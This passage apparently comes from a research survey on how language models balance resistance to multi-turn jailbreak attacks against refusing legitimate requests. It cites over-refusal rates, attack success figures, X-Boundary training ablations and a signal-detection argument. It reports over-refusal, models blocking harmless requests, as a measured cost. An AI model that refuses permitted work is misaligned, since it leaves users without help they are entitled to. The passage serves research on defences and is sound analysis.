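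How much a partial answer may give away depends on how harmful a successful manipulation would be. If one successful manipulation is as bad as 50 refusals, partial answers are better than refusals as long as they do less than about 22% of its harm. If one is as bad as 1,000 refusals, the limit is about 1.1%. Partial answers therefore suit most sensitive subjects, while flat refusal remains reasonable for the few in which even a fragment is dangerous.

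Judging by Zheng and colleagues' results, models can realistically meet half of a user's need, but how harmful their replies become varies a lot between models. The researchers rated each conversation's most harmful reply from 1 to 5, counting 4 and above as harmful. With clarifications from the user, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from covering 20.2% of the user's need to 49.9%, while its harm rating rose from 1.5 to 2.1. Qwen3-Next-80B reached 75.2%, but its rating rose from 1.5 to 3.9. Neither measure can fall as a conversation gets longer, since coverage accumulates and the harm rating is a maximum. Conversations without clarifications control for this. In those, Claude Haiku 4.5 covered only 28.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B 49.6%, so the clarifications themselves accounted for much of the increase in coverage.

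### Is the trade-off inherent?

Some evidence suggests that developers can only make models more resistant to attacks by making them refuse more legitimate requests. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the models that refused the fewest safe prompts also refused fewer of the unsafe ones. During X-Boundary's training, attack success fell steadily while over-refusal rose. Adding more borderline examples without the separation loss lowered over-refusal but raised attack success, and with 500 of them, the model's resistance to multi-turn attacks hardly improved.

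The opposing view is that models refuse too much because their training data doesn't make clear the border between harmful and harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) looks for the cause in the form of the replies. In the safety-training set it examined, most replies that contain a refusal state it before giving a reason. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to ambiguity that a conversation can resolve.

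X-Boundary's own experiments with its ingredients are the most direct evidence. Lu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, adding one ingredient each time:

| Training includes | ActorAttack succeeds | OKTest refused | PHTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn attack data | 63.0% | 19.0% | 14.7% |
| + multi-turn attack data | 15.5% | 26.0% | 43.7% |
| + borderline-safe data | 15.5% | 28.3% | 25.0% |
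| + separation loss | 17.5% | 16.7% | 15.0% |

The multi-turn data produced nearly all the resistance and tripled refusals on PHTest. The last two steps removed almost all of that increase and lowered resistance by only two points. The borderline examples, which were machine-written like PHTest, did not help on the hand-written OKTest until the researchers added the separation loss.

The August *TRACE* paper also suggests that the trade-off between resisting attacks and complying with legitimate requests is not fixed, since its method clearly beat Red Queen Guard on both. It reduced average attack success to 14.5% with almost no loss of compliance on single prompts. With Red Queen Guard, 37.5% of attacks still succeeded, and compliance on PHTest dropped from 93.2% to 71.1%.

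Signal detection theory reconciles most of these results. For a given $d'$, which measures how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the model can lower attack success only by refusing more harmless requests. If attack success is held at 10%, a model with a $d'$ of 2 would refuse about 24% of comparable harmless requests, and one with a $d'$ of 3 about 4%. Better data and better loss functions raise $d'$, and the results for X-Boundary suggest that many defences are far from the best they could do. For today's models, most of the measured loss of legitimate help therefore looks avoidable, at least on single prompts.

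No training can help a model treat a nurse and an impostor differently when both type exactly the same words. A liar can also give the clarifications that helped honest users in Zheng and colleagues' conversations. To tell such users apart, the model needs information from outside their messages. For example, a company that runs a service for hospital staff can check who its users are and say so in a developer message, which ranks above anything a user types.
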